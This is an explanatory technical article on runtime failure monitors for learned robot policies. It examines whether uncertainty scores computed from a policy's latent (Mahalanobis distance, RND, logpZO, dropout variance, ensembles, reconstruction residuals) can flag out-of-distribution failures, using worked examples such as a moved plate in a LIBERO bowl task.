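# Can latent-space uncertainty scores independently flag out-of-distribution failures in learned policies?

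## Learned policies, unfamiliar inputs and what an independent warning means

A learned policy is a model that turns a robot's observations into actions, using a rule learned from data rather than written by hand. It takes in camera images, joint angles and often a written instruction, and outputs commands such as small movements of a gripper. In imitation learning, a common method for robot arms, people steer the robot through a task many times and engineers fit a neural network to the recordings. The resulting policy can work very well in scenes like the recorded ones but fail in a scene that differs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) argues that robots in everyday human spaces need both demonstrated capability and mechanisms around the policy that catch problems while it runs.

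One such mechanism is a runtime monitor, a program that computes a number at every step and raises an alarm when the number passes a threshold. Many monitors compute this number from the policy's latent, its internal representation of the scene, and treat it as a measure of uncertainty. This is practical because the policy has already computed the latent, and many of these scores need no recordings of failures, which are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect. But when the latent misrepresents the scene, the monitor may miss the failure because its score is based on the same error.

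### The bowl and the plate

A policy of this kind has two parts. An encoder h maps the observation o to a vector, the latent z = h(o), and an action head computes the action from z alone. The head often produces an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, in one pass. One example is π0, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model and steered by a written instruction. In the experiments of *FailureSpot* (2026), a method for detecting when a robot starts to fail, π0 predicts 50 actions at a time and executes five of them before it replans.

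LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop manipulation, includes the task of picking up a black bowl and placing it on a plate. Suppose the plate sits in roughly the same spot in every demonstration, and someone then moves it 15 centimetres to the left. If the latent encodes the plate's position and the head has learned to use it, the arm follows the plate. But if the latent hardly changes, the arm drops the bowl on the bare table at the old spot. A score computed from that latent hardly changes either, because the latent is its only source of information about the scene.

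Moving objects does cause failures on this scale. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a version of the benchmark with altered scenes, reports that VLAs with success rates above 90% on the standard tasks nearly collapse when objects start in new positions. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA and π0 both scored zero, and the newer π0.5 scored 0.38. Some later policies do better. *RageVLA* (2026) reports a success rate of 0.65 on LIBERO-PRO, compared with at most 0.25 for the three earlier models with comparable figures, though its training on augmented data may have made rearranged scenes more familiar.

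### Unfamiliar inputs and failures

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution than the training data. The moved plate is OOD whatever the arm does next. Failure depends on the outcome, so a policy can succeed on an OOD input or fail on an in-distribution one.

| | The policy succeeds | The policy fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | The plate is in its usual place and the bowl lands on it. | The plate is in its usual place, but the bowl slips out of the gripper. |
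| **OOD input** | The tablecloth has a new colour, which makes no difference to the arm's movement. | The plate is in a new place and the arm releases the bowl over the old one. |

A perfect OOD detector raises an alarm only in the bottom row. If used as a failure detector, it is wrong in two cells because it raises a false alarm over the tablecloth and misses the slipped bowl.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how much this distinction matters. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which f gives the right answer, and argue that a monitor should detect inputs outside that set. A network with different weights will probably have a different scope, even if the training distribution is the same. To measure how many errors OOD detection would miss, they used the known labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector,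 which they tested with 27 OOD image datasets and two network architectures. Such a detector should do best when the OOD images come from classes the network never learned, because the network gets all of them wrong. Even then, the median share of the network's errors that it caught was below 93%, because the network also made mistakes on images from the training distribution. The share was lower still when the OOD images were blurred, brightened or adversarially altered.

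They also doubt that "OOD" has a sharp boundary. As they brightened the test photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard image-classification dataset, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Someone would have to choose where familiar brightness ends and unfamiliar brightness begins.

An earlier robotics paper, *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (McAllister, Kahn and colleagues, 2018), makes a similar point with a ground robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. The robot may drive well under black ceilings even while a detector of novel images constantly outputs high uncertainty.

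Recent benchmarks include many cases where policies succeed on unfamiliar inputs or fail on familiar ones. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) cites overall success rates of 85.7% for π0.5 and 83.9% for VLANeXt on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark of perturbed scenes, so both policies usually succeed despite the changes. Success can depend heavily on the kind of perturbation. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), the policy X-VLA scores 0% under six of 22 static perturbations and over 90% under ten others. Policies also fail on familiar inputs. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) gives success rates for ten ordinary versions of the bowl task, ranging from 94% when the bowl starts next to a ramekin to 50% when it starts on top of one.

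The table simplifies what happens on a real robot, because success belongs to a whole rollout (one recorded attempt at a task) and novelty belongs to a moment within it. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) treats failed rollouts as OOD by construction, on the grounds that the demonstrations contain only successes. This argument has some merit. Once the bowl has slipped and rolled away, the camera shows a scene that no demonstration contains, and a novelty score can react even though the attempt began normally. But the argument doesn't cover the tablecloth case, and it is weaker for a failure that looks much like a success, such as a part that ends up slightly tilted on its peg. *SAFE* (2025), which presents a failure detector for VLAs, calls the assumption that every unseen scenario is a failure "overly restrictive" for policies meant to attempt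 new tasks.

### What "independently" can mean

A score that flags failures "independently" may be one that suffices without any other monitor. The word may also mean that the score comes from separate machinery, such as a second network or a different sensor. Or it may be a statistical claim that the score misses no more often on inputs the policy gets wrong than on other inputs.

A monitor can have one of these properties without the others. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a system that raises an alarm only when two scores are both high, one for the novelty of the observation and one for the uncertainty of the planned actions. The novelty score is partly separate from the policy because it comes from two extra networks, but both take their input from the policy's own frozen encoder. If that encoder misrepresents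 the plate's position, both networks receive the same error.

Independence of errors is the property that settles how many failures get through. Take 1,000 OOD inputs. The policy errs on 20% of them, which is 200, and the detector stays silent on 10%, which is 100. If the silences fall without regard to the policy's errors, 10% of the 200 errors go undetected: 20 inputs, or 2% of the total. If every silence falls on an error, 100 go undetected, or 10% of the total. A test of OOD detection gives the same result in both cases, 90% of unfamiliar inputs flagged. Measured against the policy's errors, the detector catches 90% in one case and 50% in the other. In general,

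P(error and silence) = P(error) × P(silence) + Cov(error, silence),

where the covariance measures how far the two events occur together beyond chance. Here it is zero for independent errors and 0.08 for full overlap. It can also be negative. A monitor that happened to be most alert exactly where the policy is weak would let through less than 2%.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured this joint quantity, which they call residual hazard, for a network that locates runways in landing images. Under their strongest Gaussian noise, the network erred on 81.6% of images. A monitor that read the network's internal features missed nearly all of these errors, leaving a residual hazard of 76.9%. Their figures imply that it raised an alarm on about 6% of the images the network got wrong and about 46% of those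 it got right. If its alarms had been independent of the network's errors, the same overall alarm rate would have left a lower residual hazard of 71%. One likely reason is that the monitor inspects the features of each runway the network detects, so it has nothing to inspect when the network detects none.

Dario and colleagues also tried a monitor that ignores the network and measures four properties of the raw image, including brightness and saturation. Under the same noise it missed no errors, but only because it rejected every image, including the 18.4% that the network had handled correctly. Under a medium level of frosted blur, the two monitors were equally poor, each missing about 33%. Evidence from outside the network helps when the change in the input affects what is being measured.

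### How to grade a monitor

Researchers mostly compare scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. If two failures score 9 and 4 and three successes score 5, 3 and 2, the failure scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A score unrelated to failure gets 0.5 on average.

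An AUROC for OOD detection doesn't show how well a score detects failures, because the two tasks separate different groups of inputs. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2024) reports AUROCs for both tasks, using the same networks and scores. On breast ultrasound images, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a latent lies from the average training latents, reached 77.1% at telling images with unfamiliar annotations from images without them. It reached only 52.7%, barely above chance, at telling wrong diagnoses from right ones. The network's output confidence was worse at detecting the annotations, at 55.8%, but better at detecting wrong diagnoses, at 66.3%.

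AUROC can be computed without choosing a threshold, but a monitor needs one to decide when to raise an alarm. Once the threshold is set, the true positive rate is the share of failed rollouts that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of successful rollouts that it does not flag. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. If 90 of 100 rollouts succeed, a monitor that never raises an alarm has an ordinary accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

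Detection time is the moment of the first alarm, which Römer and colleagues express as a fraction of the maximum rollout length and compute only for failures that the monitor catches. They point out that this metric is easy to game, since a monitor that flags everything at the first step has a perfect detection time. A monitor that waits until the last step can be very accurate but useless. In their chair-pushing experiment, a clustering score achieved a detection time of 0.00 with a balanced accuracy of 0.50. Scores that add up over a rollout can mislead in a subtler way. Failed attempts tend to last longer than successful ones, so their sums grow larger even if nothing in the score reacts to the failure. *FailureSpot* evaluates timing more strictly by grading the alarm at every timestep and comparing the first alarm with the moment the failure began.

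### Conformal thresholds

Much recent work sets the threshold by conformal prediction, which requires only successful rollouts. In the simplest version, engineers collect n successful rollouts, record the highest score in each, and sort these n values. For a tolerated false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest value, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With 50 rollouts and α = 5%, the product is 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, so the threshold is the 49th smallest value, which is the second highest.

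If the next successful rollout comes from the same source as the fifty, then by symmetry its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. Only the top two places trigger an alarm, so the probability of a false alarm is 2/51, or 3.9%. At a rate of 5%, the rule needs at least 19 successes; with ten, the threshold would be the eleventh smallest of ten values, which does not exist. This matters in practice because Römer and colleagues had ten calibration rollouts for each of their real-robot tasks. Xu and colleagues, *SAFE* and *FailureSpot* all use a refined version in which the threshold varies during the rollout, because scores rise and fall even in successful rollouts.

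The guarantee covers only false alarms. A score that drew one random number per rollout would also satisfy it, and would catch about 4% of failures. Römer and colleagues state that their proposition concerns the recognition of successes, "not failures". A low false-alarm rate also does not make each alarm trustworthy. *SAFE* describes an alarm at level α as declaring a failure "with nominal confidence 1 − α", which could be misread as the probability that the alarm is correct. If 50 of 1,000 rollouts fail, and the monitor catches half of them and flags 5% of the successes, it raises 25 true alarms and about 48 false ones.

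Even the bound on false alarms holds only for successes like those in the calibration set. When Xu and colleagues tested a two-armed robot using thresholds calibrated in familiar conditions, most scores did worse if the robot had to start from a crumpled towel or wipe with a towel of a new colour. At times they flagged nearly every rollout, including successes. The successful attempts in these conditions were often slow or jerky, and the researchers wonder whether some should count as failures. Their remedy is to calibrate thresholds separately for each setting, which requires collecting successes in a new setting before the monitor can run there. In simulation, where the change was a bumped camera, the thresholds from familiar conditions still worked well.

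## How the uncertainty scores are computed and what each one assumes

A conformal threshold limits only false alarms, so a monitor's ability to catch failures depends on the score it uses. Most scores measure the distance between the current latent and the training latents, the spread of several predictions for the same input, or a decoder's error in reconstructing the image. The scores differ in how much of the calculation relies on the policy's encoder h and in what they assume about unfamiliar inputs.

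To set up a score on latents, engineers first run the trained encoder over recordings of successful runs and store the outputs. Xu and colleagues use the demonstrations that trained the policy, and Römer and colleagues use 10 or 50 successful rollouts. Xu and colleagues' stored vector combines image features with the robot's own state, such as whether the gripper is open. It has 274 numbers in a simulated peg task and 6,732 in a real spill-wiping task. They noticed that scores learned from these vectors sometimes relied more on the simple state information than on the images. Such a score would react weakly to a moved plate, even if the image features had changed.

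### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance of a latent z from the average training latent takes into account how much the training latents varied in each direction. Saxena and Scheinker (2026), in *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, write its square as

d²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ (Σ + εI)⁻¹ (z − μ).

Here μ is the mean of the training latents and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. Some authors take the square root of the score. This doesn't change how inputs are ranked, so a monitor raises the same alarms if its threshold is converted to match.

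In a constructed example, two features vary independently, the training latents have variance 100 along the first and 1 along the second, and ε is zero. A shift of 10 from the mean along the first scores 10²/100 = 1, and a shift of 3 along the second scores 3²/1 = 9. The smaller shift scores higher because it is three standard deviations from the mean, while the larger is only one. If the training latents are Gaussian, about 61% of familiar latents score above 1, but only 1.1% score above 9.

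The formula has no term for the action head. If the head outputs the first feature as its action and doesn't use the second, the shift that scores 1 changes the action by 10, while the shift that scores 9 doesn't change it. Using the distance to predict failures therefore assumes that rare shifts in the latent are also the harmful ones.

The formula adds εI to Σ because Σ often has no inverse. If a feature never changed in training, its variance is zero, and the formula would divide by zero. Σ also has no inverse when there are fewer training latents than features. With 6,732 features, Σ has about 22.7 million distinct entries to estimate. Adding εI makes the matrix invertible, but the value of ε then determines how strongly the score reacts in directions where the training data never varied. Along such a direction, a shift of 0.1 adds 1 to the score if ε is 0.01, and 100 if ε is 0.0001.

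The distance also treats the training latents as one cloud around one mean. But latents from a pick-and-place task may form separate clusters because the task has distinct phases. In a constructed example with one feature, half the training latents lie around −10 and half around +10, with variance 1 inside each cluster. The overall mean is 0 and the variance is 101. A latent at 0 gets the lowest possible score, 0, even though training latents almost never fall there, while a latent at the center of either cluster scores about 1.

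Computing the score at run time takes one multiplication of a vector by a stored matrix. The formula does not require z to come from the policy's encoder. Saxena and Scheinker, who monitor a controller for a particle accelerator, train a separate variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them. Their VAE compresses 16,000 measurements of the beam's shape to three numbers. They set μ to zero and Σ to the identity matrix because VAE training pushes the latents towards a standard Gaussian. The score is then essentially the squared length of z.

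*Quantifying Distribution Shifts and Uncertainties for Enhanced Model Robustness in Machine Learning* (Flovik, 2024) computes the distance without an encoder, directly on the three inputs of its model, which are the temperature, volume and amount of a simulated gas. This is hard to do for a robot with image inputs, because a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels would need a covariance matrix with about 19 billion distinct entries.

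### Densities, neighbours and clusters

In *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020) generalize distance scores by estimating the probability density p of the training latents and using the "surprise" −log p(z) as the score. If p is a single Gaussian, the surprise is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant. Their image models use a mixture of several Gaussians for each class, which can fit separate clusters. They also show that scores from early layers tend to mark more new inputs as unfamiliar than scores from late layers.

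Densities are hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions, so Postels and colleagues first shrink the latents with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of largest variance. This can remove the shifts that the score is meant to detect. In the first constructed example, PCA with one component keeps the direction with variance 100, so the shift of 3 along the other direction scores 0 instead of 9.

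A nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of the cloud. It is the distance from z to the k-th closest training latent, for a small k such as 5. In the case with two clusters, a latent at 0 lies far from its neighbours and correctly gets a high score. The monitor has to keep the training latents in memory and search them at every step. Storing 100,000 latents of 6,732 numbers would take about 2.7 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Plain distance also gives every direction the same weight, so a shift of 10 along the direction with variance 100 can score higher than a shift of 3 along the direction with variance 1.

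PCA-KMeans is a variant that needs less computation. In the version Xu and colleagues tested, the program reduces the dimension of the training latents with PCA, groups them into 64 clusters and stores the centre of each. At run time it reduces the new latent in the same way and reports the distance to the nearest centre, which takes only 64 comparisons. The method combines the weaknesses of PCA and plain distance. It also treats all clusters as equally wide, so a normal latent at the edge of a broad cluster can score higher than an abnormal one just outside a narrow cluster.

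### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) replaces distance with the error of a trained network. Engineers create a target network g with random weights and never train it. They then train a second network f to reproduce g's outputs on familiar data. The score is the remaining error,

s(z) = ‖f(z) − g(z)‖²,

or its square root. On familiar latents f has had practice and the error is small. On unfamiliar ones, the hope is that f has learned nothing useful and the error grows.

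The score can miss unfamiliar inputs because the imitator f may match the target g well far beyond its training data. In the extreme case, where both networks are linear and the training latents vary in every direction, f can recover g exactly, and the score is then zero for every input. Real target networks are nonlinear, so designers have to balance the two networks. Römer and colleagues use six layers for f and four for g, so that f is large enough to fit the familiar data well.

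Römer and colleagues say they build both networks on the policy's frozen encoder because unusual latents indicate failure better than unusual raw images do, and because a ready-made encoder lets them train f on very few rollouts. With so few rollouts, they use the same ones to train f and to set the threshold. They acknowledge that their bound on false alarms strictly requires separate sets, but report that sharing one worked well in their experiments. Sharing probably biases the detector towards false alarms, since f was trained on the calibration rollouts and its errors there will tend to be smaller than on new successes.

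Xu and colleagues give RND the planned actions as well as the latent, so the score can rise when an action is unusual for the current latent. But the policy computes its actions from the latent (and, in a generative policy, some random noise), so the actions add no information about the scene.

### logpZO

Xu and colleagues also introduced logpZO, a score based on flow matching, which trains a network to transform one distribution into another. During training, they pair each latent z with a random vector n from a standard Gaussian distribution. They pick a point on the straight line between the two, z + s(n − z) with s between 0 and 1, and train a network v to output the direction n − z at that point. Following these directions from s = 0 to s = 1 turns familiar latents into approximately Gaussian noise. An unfamiliar latent should end up far from the origin, so the score is the squared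 length of the end point.

For Gaussian latents, the complete path gives the same scores as the Mahalanobis distance. In the example with variances 100 and 1, an ideal flow divides the first coordinate by 10 and returns the second to its starting value, so the two shifts again score 1 and 9. With two clusters at −10 and +10, the flow has to stretch the sparse region between them. A latent at exactly 0 stays at 0 by symmetry and gets the lowest possible score, as it did with the Mahalanobis distance.

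logpZO measures how likely the flow's end point is but leaves out how much the flow stretched the space on the way, which a true density would also include. Xu and colleagues tested a companion score that includes the stretching, but they expected logpZO to do better because the extra term is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

The step-by-step recipe for logpZO replaces the path with a single step from z to z + v(z, 0), which changes what the score measures. At s = 0, the point on the line is z itself, regardless of the noise vector drawn. Since the noise averages zero, the best output for v under the usual squared loss is −z, which puts the end point at zero. With an ideal network, every familiar latent would score 0. With a real one, the score is the squared error between the network's output and −z. In this form, logpZO works much like RND with a known target instead of a random one.

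This score is fast enough for a robot. On one graphics card, Xu and colleagues measured 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC, which samples 256 action predictions per step and checks whether successive plans agree.

### Dropout variance

Dropout began as a training method that sets a random share of a network's units to zero at each step, so that units depend less on one another. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed leaving it on after training. The monitor sends the same input through the network T times, each time with a different random set of units set to zero, and uses the variance of the T outputs as its score. The method works with any network trained with dropout, and the passes can run in parallel.

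Gal and Ghahramani justify this with a Bayesian argument. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single set of values, and the posterior is that distribution after the training data have narrowed it. They showed that dropout training approximately fits the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a probabilistic model of functions. Each pattern of silenced units then counts as one draw from the posterior, and the spread of the outputs estimates epistemic uncertainty, the part that more data could remove. Their full formula also adds a term for noise in the data, but this term is the same for every input, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

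The amount of computation depends on where dropout is applied. If only the action head uses it, the encoder runs once and the head runs T times, and the score depends on the observation only through z. If the encoder uses it too, the monitor needs T full passes, each producing a slightly different latent. All of these latents come from the same trained weights, so if the encoder hardly responds to the plate's position, dropping a tenth of the units is unlikely to change that.

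For a linear head, the variance has an exact formula. Let the output be the sum of weights w_i times features z_i. Dropout silences each feature with probability p and, in the common version, divides the surviving ones by 1 − p to keep the average output the same. The variance is then

Var = p/(1 − p) × Σ (w_i z_i)².

With p = 0.1, the factor in front is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. In a hypothetical head with two weights of 1, an input with features (1, 1) gets a variance of 0.11 × 2 = 0.22. An input with features (0.1, 0.1) gets 0.11 × 0.02 = 0.0022, a hundredth as much. Gal and Ghahramani don't rescale the surviving units, which changes the values to 0.18 and 0.0018 but leaves the ratio at 100.

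The score measures how strongly the input drives the head, and its formula doesn't refer directly to the training data. In this example, the standard deviation is 24% of the output for both inputs. If an unfamiliar object excites few of the features that the policy learned, its uncertainty score will therefore be near zero.

*Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (2025) argues the opposite, that unfamiliar inputs rely on a broader set of parameters than familiar ones, so removing some at random changes the output more. This can also happen under the linear formula. Ten features of 0.5, each with weight 1, give a variance of 0.28, compared with 0.22 for the familiar input. Whether an unfamiliar input gives a higher or lower variance than a familiar one depends on how the encoder responds to it, and the Bayesian argument is not enough to predict that.

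Gal and Ghahramani's experiments suggest that the type of network matters. They trained networks on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii and asked for predictions far beyond the measured period. The predictions were not sensible, but dropout variance marked them as uncertain. They drew the uncertainty band at two standard deviations for a network with ReLU units, whose outputs can grow without limit, but at eight, to make it visible, for a network with tanh units, whose outputs cannot exceed 1. A difference in this direction is expected from the linear formula, since bounded features limit the variance. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, includes its own example of a clear failure, in which the dropout band stays narrow far from the data while the average prediction departs from the true function.

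### Does the variance shrink with more data?

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) raises a more basic objection, stated as a lemma, that the spread of a dropout model's outputs need not shrink as data accumulates. Dropout training minimises the average loss over the dataset, so copying every example a thousand times leaves the best weights unchanged. If the dropout rate is fixed in advance, the spread of the outputs is unchanged too. A Bayesian model that counts each copy as a new observation would become more certain. For example, if it estimates a quantity from measurements with noise of variance 1, the variance of its estimate is about 0.1 after ten measurements and 0.001 after a thousand.

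Osband and colleagues call their lemma "somewhat contrived", since nobody collects exact copies of data. But it shows that the size of the reported uncertainty depends partly on the dropout rate, which an engineer chooses.

One Bayesian reply is to learn the dropout rate rather than fix it. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) argue that a fixed rate represents uncertainty poorly, because the network can then reduce its variance only by shrinking its weights, which it also needs to fit the data. Their training objective includes a term that pushes the rate towards 0.5, but the term's weight is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so the rate should fall towards zero as data accumulate. They tested this on points scattered around a straight line. The learned rates were close to 0.5 with 10 points and ranged from 0.2 to 0.4 across the layers with 10,000, by which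 point epistemic uncertainty had also fallen. Osband and colleagues accept that tuning the rate improves the approximation, but note that it doesn't guarantee how fast or how closely the result approaches exact Bayesian inference.

This dispute matters less for a monitor whose threshold is set from calibration rollouts. In the linear head, lowering p from 0.1 to 0.05 roughly halves every score. The conformal threshold falls by the same factor, so the monitor raises the same alarms. The input with features (0.1, 0.1) still gets a score a hundredth the size of the score for (1, 1). A learned rate can correct the overall size of the uncertainty, but not which inputs look uncertain.

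### Ensemble disagreement

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task from different random starting weights, and sometimes on different samples of the data. The monitor gives all of them the same input and measures the spread of their outputs, for example the variance

D(o) = (1/K) Σ (a_k − ā)²,

where a_k is the action of model k, ā is the average action and K is the number of models. The assumption is that models which agree on familiar inputs, because the data force them to, will differ elsewhere.

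Suppose five models each choose where to release the bowl after someone has moved the plate by 15 centimetres. If three choose the old spot and two the new one, the standard deviation is 7.3 centimetres, and the monitor can detect the disagreement. If all five choose the old spot, the disagreement is zero even though every model is wrong. This second outcome is plausible when the plate never moved in the demonstrations, because all five models learned from the same recordings.

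Separate models have separate encoders, so one may respond to the plate's position even if the others do not. Training and running them takes K times as much compute as a single policy. Xu and colleagues left ensembles out of their comparison partly for this reason, and partly because earlier work had found RND more accurate. A design that needs less compute puts several action heads on one encoder, which runs once, and each head computes its own action from z. The disagreement is then a function of z alone, like dropout variance in the head. The heads may extrapolate differently when z is unusual, but if moving the plate does not change z, it does not change their disagreement either.

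Osband and colleagues point out that ordinary training does little to make the members differ where there are no data. If every reward in the training data is zero, all the members may learn to predict zero everywhere. They therefore add a fixed random network, which they call a prior function, to each member, and train only the other part so that the sum fits the data. Training cancels the random parts on familiar inputs, so the members agree there but tend to differ elsewhere. For linear models with Gaussian noise, they prove that this procedure, combined with random noise in the training targets, draws samples from the exact posterior. If the members share an encoder, though, a prior function can react to information missing from z only if it reads the image directly.

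Generative policies can produce different but equally good actions for the same input, which complicates any score based on spread. Römer and colleagues therefore measure entropy instead of variance. Their score draws a batch of action chunks, sorts the values for each future step into bins and adds up the entropies over the steps. In a constructed case, half the sampled actions are −1 (pass the obstacle on the left) and half are +1 (pass on the right). The variance is 1 for this split but only 0.33 for actions spread evenly between −1 and +1, some of which would hit the obstacle. With ten equal bins, the entropy is 0.69 for the split and 2.30 for the even spread, so the dangerous case scores higher. The head still draws all the samples from the same latent.

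### Reconstruction residual

For a reconstruction residual, a decoder g tries to rebuild the input from a latent, and the score is the difference between the two. In pixels, it is usually the mean squared error,

R(o) = (1/N) Σ (o_i − ô_i)²,

where o_i is the brightness of pixel i on a scale from 0 to 1, ô_i is its rebuilt value and N is the number of pixels. Engineers train the decoder on familiar images only. Saxena and Scheinker, whose VAE includes a decoder, add up absolute differences instead of squares.

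Averaging reconstruction error over pixels gives small objects little weight. Suppose an object covers 0.1% of an image, and the decoder gets the brightness of those pixels wrong by 0.5, half the full range, but reconstructs the rest perfectly. The object adds 0.001 × 0.5² = 0.00025 to the mean squared error. An error of only 0.02 across the whole image, which a slight change in lighting might cause, adds 0.02² = 0.0004. The lighting would hardly matter to most policies, but the object might be the one the robot has to grasp. Summing the errors instead doesn't help, because both contributions grow by the same factor.

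The alternative is to compare features. A second network φ turns the image o into a vector, the decoder g predicts that vector from z, and the score is ‖φ(o) − g(z)‖². If φ responds strongly to objects and weakly to lighting, a small object can have a large effect on the score. But the score can reflect only changes that φ preserves, so it matters whether φ is a separate network or part of the policy's encoder.

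Unlike scores computed on latents, a pixel residual compares the decoder's output with the image itself, so it can detect information missing from the latent. If the policy's latent does not encode a plate's position, the decoder tends to draw the plate in its usual place, and the residual rises when the camera image shows it elsewhere. But an encoder trained to choose actions may also discard harmless detail, such as the pattern of a tablecloth. The decoder then reconstructs familiar scenes badly too, and the large background error makes the error from the plate harder to detect. A separate autoencoder, trained only to reconstruct images, avoids that problem.

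Another weakness of reconstruction error is that autoencoders can rebuild unfamiliar inputs well. Training lowers the error on familiar images but does nothing to keep it high on others. An autoencoder that has learned to copy edges and patches of colour may also copy those of an object absent from its training images.

PCA, which works as a linear autoencoder, shows this effect. Suppose the two features from the earlier example are now the input, and PCA keeps only the first direction, which has variance 100. An input at 1,000 along that direction is very far from the training data, with a squared Mahalanobis distance of 10,000, but PCA reconstructs it perfectly, so its residual is zero. A shift of 3 along the discarded direction gives a squared error of 9. The residual therefore measures departures from the patterns the autoencoder can reproduce, while a distance score on its latent measures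 how extreme an input is within those patterns. Increasing the latent's capacity lets the autoencoder reconstruct more unfamiliar inputs, but reducing it makes reconstruction of familiar inputs worse.

### What each score shares with the policy

The table groups the scores by what they share with the policy. Distance, ensemble and residual scores can each appear in two rows because they can use either the policy's encoder or a separate one.

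| Score | What it shares with the policy | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on the policy's latent | The encoder | Familiar latents form one elliptical cloud, and rare directions are the harmful ones |
| Nearest neighbours or PCA-KMeans on the policy's latent | The encoder | Plain distance between latents reflects unfamiliarity |
| RND or logpZO on the policy's latent | The encoder | The extra network does its task badly on unfamiliar latents |
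| Dropout variance in the head | The encoder and the head's weights | Unfamiliar latents drive the head strongly enough to spread its outputs |
| Several heads on one encoder | The encoder and the training data | The heads extrapolate differently |
| Action-chunk entropy | The encoder and the head | A policy in difficulty produces scattered actions |
| Ensemble of separate models | The training data and usually the network design | Separately trained models make different errors |
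| Pixel residual with a decoder on the policy's latent | The encoder, but the score also uses the image directly | The decoder rebuilds familiar scenes well from what the policy kept |
| Pixel residual of a separate autoencoder | The camera image and often the training data | The autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar scenes badly |
| Mahalanobis distance on a separate autoencoder's latent | The sensor input and often the training data | The separate latent keeps the changes that matter to the policy |

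## Why a score cannot recover what the encoder has discarded

A score computed from the output of the policy's encoder cannot use information that the encoder has discarded. If two scenes produce the same latent, no calculation on that latent can tell them apart. This can be proved in a few lines, and most of the dispute is about how often real policies meet the proof's conditions.

### Two scenes with one latent

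Let h be the encoder, π the action head and s any score computed from the latent. For an observation o, the policy's action is π(h(o)) and the monitor's score is s(h(o)). Suppose two observations o and o′ have the same latent, h(o) = h(o′). Then

s(h(o)) = s(h(o′)) and π(h(o)) = π(h(o′)).

To complete the shared-encoder argument, suppose that no single action succeeds in both scenes. The policy takes the same action in both, so it fails in at least one. If o is a familiar scene that the policy handles correctly, the failure happens in o′. The score is the same in both scenes, so a threshold that raises no alarm for o also raises none for o′.

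The proof holds for any formula for s, so it covers Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours, RND and logpZO on the policy's latent, as well as several heads sharing one encoder. Sampling actions at random changes little, because a generative policy draws them from the same distribution in both scenes. If it succeeds 90% of the time in o, it can succeed at most 10% of the time in o′. Dropout variance in the head and action-chunk entropy also have the same distribution in both scenes.

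The argument applies to one observation at a time, or to one window of observations if the policy uses several. Scores summed over a rollout also match as long as the latents do, but the latents may differ once the mistake has changed the scene. An encoder that has dropped the plate's position may still encode that the bowl now sits slightly lower than usual, on the bare table. The score can then rise, but only after the arm has released the bowl.

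### The moved plate in numbers

In a constructed version of the bowl task, the arm is holding the bowl and has to move sideways to the plate. The plate never moved in the demonstrations, so the encoder needs only two features, the gripper's distance to the right of the plate's usual spot (z₁) and the gripper's height (z₂), both in centimetres. Both features had a mean of 10 in training, with a variance of 100 for z₁ and 4 for z₂. The gripper is now at z = (20, 12).

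The squared Mahalanobis distance is (20 − 10)²/100 + (12 − 10)²/4 = 2. The head commands a movement of −z₁, or 20 centimetres to the left. With a dropout rate of 0.1 on the features, the variance of that command is 0.111 × 20² = 44.4.

Someone then moves the plate 15 centimetres to the left, so the arm should travel 35 centimetres. The gripper has not moved, and the latent is still (20, 12).

A pixel residual, unlike a score computed from z alone, can reveal that the plate has moved. Suppose the plate covers 2% of the image, is brighter than the table by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and doesn't overlap its old position. A decoder that receives only z draws the plate in the old place, so the pixels at both positions, 4% of the image, are wrong by 0.5. This adds 0.04 × 0.5² = 0.01 to the mean squared error, which was 0.0004 before the move if the decoder is normally off by 0.02 at every pixel.

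| | Plate in its usual place | Plate 15 cm to the left |
|---|---|---|
| Movement needed | 20 cm | 35 cm |
| Movement commanded | 20 cm | 20 cm |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 2 | 2 |
| Dropout variance in the head | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Pixel residual | 0.0004 | 0.0104 |

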